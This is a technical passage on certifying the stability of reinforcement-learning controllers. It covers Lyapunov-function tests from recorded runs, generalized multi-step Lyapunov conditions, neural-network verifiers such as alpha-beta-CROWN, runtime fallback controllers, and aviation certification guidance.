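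### What recorded runs can refute

An engineer can test the controller by fixing V, running the controller and logging the change in V at every step. If V rises even once inside the level set, by more than sensor noise can explain, the claim that V falls throughout the set is false. The loop may still be stable, since another function might fall where V rises. A run that diverges or settles away from the target is more serious, because it disproves the claim that the loop converges to the target.

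Negative increments prove much less, because V can fall at every step of a run that doesn't converge to 0. For instance, the policy u = −0.7x + 0.1 turns the running example into x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.1. From x = 4, the state moves to 2.1, 1.15, 0.675 and so on. V = x² falls at every step, but the state converges to 0.2 instead of 0.

Two easy precautions catch the fault. The first is to start some runs close to the target. From x = 0.1, the state moves to 0.15 and V rises. The second is to check the fraction of V lost at each step, not just the sign of the increment. If V must lose half its value per step, this loop fails the test once x is below 0.48.

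Random starts also give a statistical bound on the failure rate. If N independent starts all pass, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of starts drawn the same way would fail, or 0.3% after 1,000 successes. Successive states of one run are not independent, so they do not count as separate starts. The engineer must also draw the starts after fixing V and the policy, because a function trained on the test starts will naturally pass on them.

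### A finite-sample guarantee

In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of data. They want to infer stability itself, with a stated probability, from N runs of T steps each. They use mean square stability, which requires the expected squared distance to the target to tend to zero from every start within some fixed distance of the target.

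Let c be the squared distance to the target, capped at c_max. The Lyapunov candidate L must lie between two positive multiples of c, and b denotes the upper multiple. The theorem makes three assumptions about the closed loop and the test:

- The distribution of visited states converges to a unique long-run distribution.
- The starting states can fall anywhere within some neighbourhood of the target.
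- The gap between the current and long-run distributions, summed over the first T steps, is at most 2T^a for some a below 1.

The engineer then computes one number from the data, the average of L(x_{t+1}) − L(x_t) + αc_t over all runs and steps. If it is at most −ε, and if

T ≥ ((b + α)c_max/ε)^{1/(1−a)},

the theorem declares the loop mean square stable with probability at least

1 − exp(−2N[(ε − 2(b + α)c_max·T^{a−1})/((2b + α)c_max)]²).

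More runs reduce the error of the sample average, so the probability of a wrong verdict shrinks exponentially with N. This probability is over the draw of the test runs, since a given loop is either stable or not. Longer runs reduce the bias from stopping before the loop reaches its long-run behaviour.

The two conditions cannot both hold. The increments telescope, as they do for LAC, and L never exceeds b·c_max, so their average over T steps is at least −b·c_max/T. The cost term can only raise this average. The average can therefore reach −ε only if T is at most b·c_max/ε, but the other condition requires T to be at least (b + α)c_max/ε, which is larger.

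Han and colleagues' own settings show how large the conflict is. They use α = 0.005, ε = 0.0001 and c_max = 1,000, and their design makes b at least 0.01. With b = 0.01, the runs would have to last at least 150,000 steps for the theorem to apply, but at most 100,000 steps for the average to pass. Their runs lasted 250 steps. Even if the conflict is ignored and each run is infinitely long, the formula requires about 94 billion runs for 95% confidence, and they collected 20 per update.

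The problem comes from the theorem behind LAC, which this theorem builds on. It is sounder to count how many of the same runs reach the target and apply the 3/N rule, which bounds only the share of starts that fail.

L-REINFORCE, the learning algorithm in the same work, does not depend on the theorem. The classic REINFORCE method runs the policy and makes each action more or less likely according to the costs that followed it. Han and colleagues differentiate the average above with respect to the policy's weights. Because the increments cancel, each action is weighted by α times the sum of later costs, plus L at the final state. With α = 1 and L = c, this is REINFORCE with one more step of cost. L-REINFORCE is therefore REINFORCE with a learned penalty on the final state, much like the undiscounted shaping discussed earlier.

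In a simulated cart-pole test, L-REINFORCE brought the cart back to the centre from several starts, while REINFORCE left the cart off position and the pole oscillating. Both policies chose at random among pushes of −10, 0 and 10 newtons. Such a policy gives every push some probability in every state, including the target, so the mean squared distance from the target cannot tend to zero while the policy samples its actions. The control loop therefore cannot have the property that the theorem describes, even though the plots show good balancing.

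### Requiring a weighted decrease over several steps

A certificate for a fixed policy is often hard to find because V must fall at every single step. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax this. A generalized Lyapunov function is positive definite and satisfies

(1/M)[w_1V(x_{t+1}) + … + w_MV(x_{t+M})] < V(x_t)

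at every state except the target, where the weights w_i are non-negative, average at least 1 and may depend on the state.

If a weighted average of the next M values of V is below the current value, at least one of those values must also be below it. V therefore reaches a new low within every M steps, and these lows tend to zero. The state can drift away from the target between lows, but a Lipschitz closed loop limits how far it can go in M steps. The target is thus still asymptotically stable.

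In the two-variable loop that sends (p, q) to (0.5p + 5q, 0.5q), V = p² + q² is not a Lyapunov function, because it rises from 1 to 25.25 in one step from (0, 1). But after six steps V is below its starting value from every nonzero state, so it is a generalized Lyapunov function with M = 6 and all the weight on the last step.

With constant weights, the relaxed condition also yields an ordinary Lyapunov function. For M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, it is

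W(x_t) = V(x_t) + 0.8V(x_{t+1}),

whose one-step increment is 0.2V(x_{t+1}) + 0.8V(x_{t+2}) − V(x_t), exactly the quantity that the two-step condition makes negative. Long and colleagues give a different formula, V(x_t) + βV(x_{t+1}) with β below 0.2, and it can fail. If V takes the values 1, 3 and 0.4 along a run, the two-step condition holds, but their sum rises from at most 1.6 to at least 3.

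### Correcting the value function with a residual

Long and colleagues construct V by adding a correction, which they call a residual, to the discounted value function J. They first study linear systems with quadratic costs, where the residual is also quadratic. Earlier work had shown that J plus such a residual is an ordinary Lyapunov function if γ is large enough, and matrix inequalities give a sufficient value of γ.

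One example is the system x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t with cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilizes it exactly when the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3, but the one-step inequalities certify stability only above 0.809. With two steps and weights 1.54 and 0.46, the limit drops to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it close to 1/3. The gap comes from the test, since x² falls at every step whenever the closed loop is stable. The test is conservative because the inequalities must hold for every pair of state and action, including actions the policy would never take.

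For policies trained by reinforcement learning, a neural network supplies the residual and another supplies the weights. The candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

where φ is the residual network and β is a small constant. This form is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the networks compute. Training simulates the fixed policy for M steps from sampled states and penalizes violations of the weighted decrease.

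Long and colleagues applied this to policies trained to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. For the pendulum, they trained policies with PPO, SAC and a planning method called TD-MPC, and used M = 15. For the cart-pole, they used SAC and TD-MPC with M = 20, and left out PPO because its policy failed from some starting states. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. They excluded a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of on it.

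These test results are strong, but they are not certificates in the sense of Lyapunov's theorem. For the pendulum, the condition probably fails at some states. If a network takes the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs, its output varies continuously around the full circle. It swings the pendulum up clockwise from some starting states and anticlockwise from others, so there must be a starting state in between from which it does neither. Random sampling will practically never hit such a state.

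Long and colleagues also trained small controllers together with V and proved that the weighted decrease, with fixed weights, holds over a region. The table gives the volume of the certified region for one, two and three steps, and the share of the tested box that the largest region fills.

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 16% |
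| Vehicle following a circle | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 | 4% |

The pendulum's region doubled, and the other two grew by about 10%. Some of this growth may come from tuning, because a grid search chose the weights for the pendulum and the vehicle, while the one-step version has no weights to tune. The proofs also took longer because the verifier must track the state over several steps. All three models use Euler steps of 0.05 seconds, so the proofs apply to the simulated systems and don't account for integration error.

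### How a verifier proves a decrease

A formal verifier tries to prove that no state in a region violates the decrease condition. Satisfiability solvers such as dReal treat this as a logic problem and search for a violating state. dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may be spurious, but if it reports that none exists, that result is a proof.

Bound propagation is usually faster for neural networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies it to control. The verifier breaks the policy, the dynamics and V into elementary operations and bounds each operation above and below with linear functions. It then combines these bounds into a linear lower bound on the decrease in V over a whole box of states. Because this bound is linear, its minimum over the box is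 easy to compute.

The running example with gain 0.7 shows why linear bounds help. The decrease in V is x² − (0.5x)². On the interval from 0.5 to 1, the first term is at least 0.25 and the second is at most 0.25, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 0, which is too weak to prove that V decreases. A tangent gives x² ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625, and a chord gives (0.5x)² ≤ 0.375x − 0.125. The difference between these linear bounds is 1.125x − 0.4375, which is at least 0.125 on the interval. This is below the true minimum decrease of 0.1875 but still proves that V decreases.

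If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each part, where straight lines fit more closely. Splitting the interval at 0.75 would have made even the crude bound conclusive. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Before splitting, it runs a gradient search for counterexamples, which quickly rules out plainly wrong candidates. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

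The level set of a neural V rarely has the shape of a box. Li and colleagues therefore verify that every state in a surrounding box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region to be certified.
- The next state stays in the box, and V at the next state is at most (1 − κ)V(x).

Every trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there and converges. The next-state condition also rules out jumps out of the box, which are possible in discrete time. Requiring a large κ shrinks the certified region. In the running example, with the motor limited to 1 unit, the true region of attraction is |x| < 5, but requiring κ = 0.1 reduces the certified part to |x| < 3.98.

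The decrease is hard to check at the target itself, because it is zero there. The tutorial's sample code accepts a violation of up to 0.000001. With κ = 0.1, V can then stop falling once it reaches 0.00001, so the check proves convergence only to a tiny set around the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves convergence to the target itself for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables. It uses dReal away from the target and the eigenvalues of the linearized loop close to it.

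That final step is possible only if the policy keeps the system at rest at the target. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates for a solver or the proof checker Lean to check. The paper revisits a vehicle whose earlier controller did not keep it at rest at the target, so the earlier proof had to exclude a ball of radius 0.1. *LLM2Cert* requires the policy to give the correct output at the target and aims to certify the whole disc of radius 0.8.

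### How far formal proofs reach

In their 2025 work on two-stage training, Li and colleagues report proofs 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's on the systems they could verify, and certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. These ratios depend on training as much as on verification. On the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so almost all uniform random samples would have landed outside it. The method draws samples on both sides of the region's estimated edge and enlarges the box as simulated trajectories travel further.

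Training can also make the later proof easier. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable, so gradient descent can raise the guaranteed decrease instead of the decrease at sampled states. On a planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

One can also certify a modest region first and then grow it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* uses the optimizer CPLEX to certify a pendulum on a box reaching 12 in each direction, and then tries to add rings out to 30. A run counts as a failure if the initial box is not certified within 15 minutes. Reporting a success rate under this rule is good practice, because a single successful proof does not show how many trained networks the verifier could not certify.

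Verification time grows steeply with the number of state variables and the size of the networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) covers six systems, the largest of which is a robot arm with eight state variables. One completed check for the arm took about 9.5 hours, and other runs were still unfinished after 12 hours.

*Hyperlyve* uses the fact that a ReLU network with one hidden layer is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the state space. If V is such a network, checking that V is positive requires only the corners of the pieces, and the slope of V is constant within each piece. On several benchmarks, the method was significantly faster than other leading verifiers. However, it checks the decrease in V with a numerical optimizer that is certain to find the worst state only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so passing the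 check after a finite run does not prove that V decreases as required.

The largest system among these results is a quadrotor with ten state variables. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, prove that it has contraction, which means that neighbouring trajectories draw together at a guaranteed rate in a suitable measure of distance. This suits tracking because it lets the vehicle converge to a moving reference. Checking a whole box of states takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner computations, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. Training the controller and the distance measure and verifying a region took under ten minutes in total, excluding compilation.

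Every such proof applies to a model of the system. The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) even replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof then covers the real vehicle only if someone also bounds the approximation error and requires the Lyapunov function to decrease by enough to allow for it. The controllers in these studies are also far smaller than the networks that control walking humanoids, and they were usually trained with the proof in mind. Long and colleagues list high-dimensional systems such as humanoids among the systems to which their method has not been extended.

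### Guarding the controller with a fallback

A designer who cannot prove stability in advance can check for a decrease during operation. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya (2022), in *On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions*, assume that a stabilizing controller is already available, for instance from classical design. The learned controller may improve on it as long as the critic keeps falling. With a sampling period of h seconds and a required rate of decrease m, the algorithm does the following at each sample:

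1. It measures the state and computes how much the critic has fallen since the last sample, with its weights unchanged.
2. If the fall is at least mh, the algorithm updates the critic and the actor by limited amounts and applies the learned action.
3. Otherwise it applies the known controller's action. It also searches for new critic weights under which that controller lowers the critic fast enough, without raising the critic's value at the present state.

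This test checks an action only after it has been applied, so a harmful action runs for one period before the fallback takes over. The limit on the actor's updates reduces the damage. The 2020 method of Osinenko and colleagues predicts the next state and enforces the decrease before acting, but it needs a model and a known control Lyapunov function.

A good fallback policy also needs a rule for when to use it. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* warns that switching arbitrarily between two stabilizing policies may not stabilize the system. For example, the loop that sends (p, q) to (0.5p + 5q, 0.5q) is stable, and so is its mirror image, which sends (p, q) to (0.5p, 5p + 0.5q). But alternating between them takes (0, 1) to (5, 0.5) and then to (2.5, 25.25), and the state diverges. Requiring the same Lyapunov function to decrease under both policies prevents this divergence.

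The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The fallback must have a Lyapunov function, although nobody needs to know it. The critic must be able to represent every positive multiple of that function, which is a strong requirement for a fixed network. Sampling must be fast enough, and the search in step 3 must succeed. The search also uses the system's rate of change under the fallback, so it still requires some knowledge of the dynamics. Osinenko and colleagues present the core of the proof and refer to their earlier work for the rest.

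### Why the guarantee is only practical

These assumptions guarantee only that the state reaches a small ball around the target, partly because the rate m is fixed. Suppose the fallback gives ẋ = −x and the critic is a multiple of x². The critic then falls at twice its own value, so its value must be at least m to meet step 3's required rate of at least 2m. Close to the target the critic is smaller than m, and step 3 does not allow its value to rise, so the search fails.

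The other reason is that the controller holds each action between samples, and close to the target the resulting prediction error can outweigh the decrease. The 2020 proof starts from the smallest decrease that the constraint guarantees outside the small ball where the method requires none. Up to half of that decrease may be lost to changes in the critic's weights, three tenths to relaxing the constraint and one tenth to prediction error, so only one tenth is sure to remain.

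To ensure convergence to the target, a designer can switch permanently to the known controller once the state is close. The switching region must lie inside a set that this controller, running at the actual sampling rate, keeps invariant and in which it stabilizes the target. The learned policy is then used only farther out, where it can improve more on the known controller's performance.

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from the same group that removes the fallback after training. The method uses the learned action if its critic value beats the best so far in the episode by a margin. Otherwise, it still uses the learned action with a probability that the algorithm raises between episodes until it reaches one. The finished network then runs alone. On benchmark tasks, the method reached the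 goal more often than those it was compared with, including after the fallback was removed.

After the handover, the theory provides a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal and staying there. Bolychev and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety constraints and that performance may degrade when the baseline is removed. An earlier paper, *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024), explains the degradation. The optimal policy reaches the goal, but errors in a learned critic can destroy that property, and the supporting policy restores it.

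### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation guidance separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers supervised and unsupervised learning in models frozen before approval, and leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly distinguishes learned systems from learning systems. A controller that adapts every millisecond, like Li and van Kampen's, is therefore harder to get approved than a frozen network.

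The European paper calls for applicants to verify that the trained model is stable across its intended operating conditions, meaning that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. A Lipschitz bound on the policy addresses this kind of stability directly. An applicant would also have to argue for the stability of the aircraft and the policy together, which a negative increment in the Lyapunov function addresses.

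Recorded runs alone cannot show that a critical function is safe enough. For large aeroplanes, the accepted target for a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, showing this from tests would take about three billion hours without a failure. Logged increments are more useful for finding faults and for checking that the model used in a proof matches the aircraft.

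A formal proof has a clearer role in certification. DO-333, a supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets applicants use formal methods for some verification objectives if they justify that the method is sound. Under that condition, an applicant could use a region proved by dReal or α,β-CROWN as evidence, together with evidence about the model and the verification tool. A pass from *Hyperlyve*'s current optimizer would be harder to defend.

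ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance, describes a similar fallback, in which a monitor bounds the behaviour of a complex function and switches to a recovery function when necessary. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller, so the applicant need not prove the network stable. Osinenko and colleagues' scheme has this structure, except that its critic keeps changing while it serves as the monitor. A fixed V that has been verified to decrease under the recovery controller would be easier to certify.
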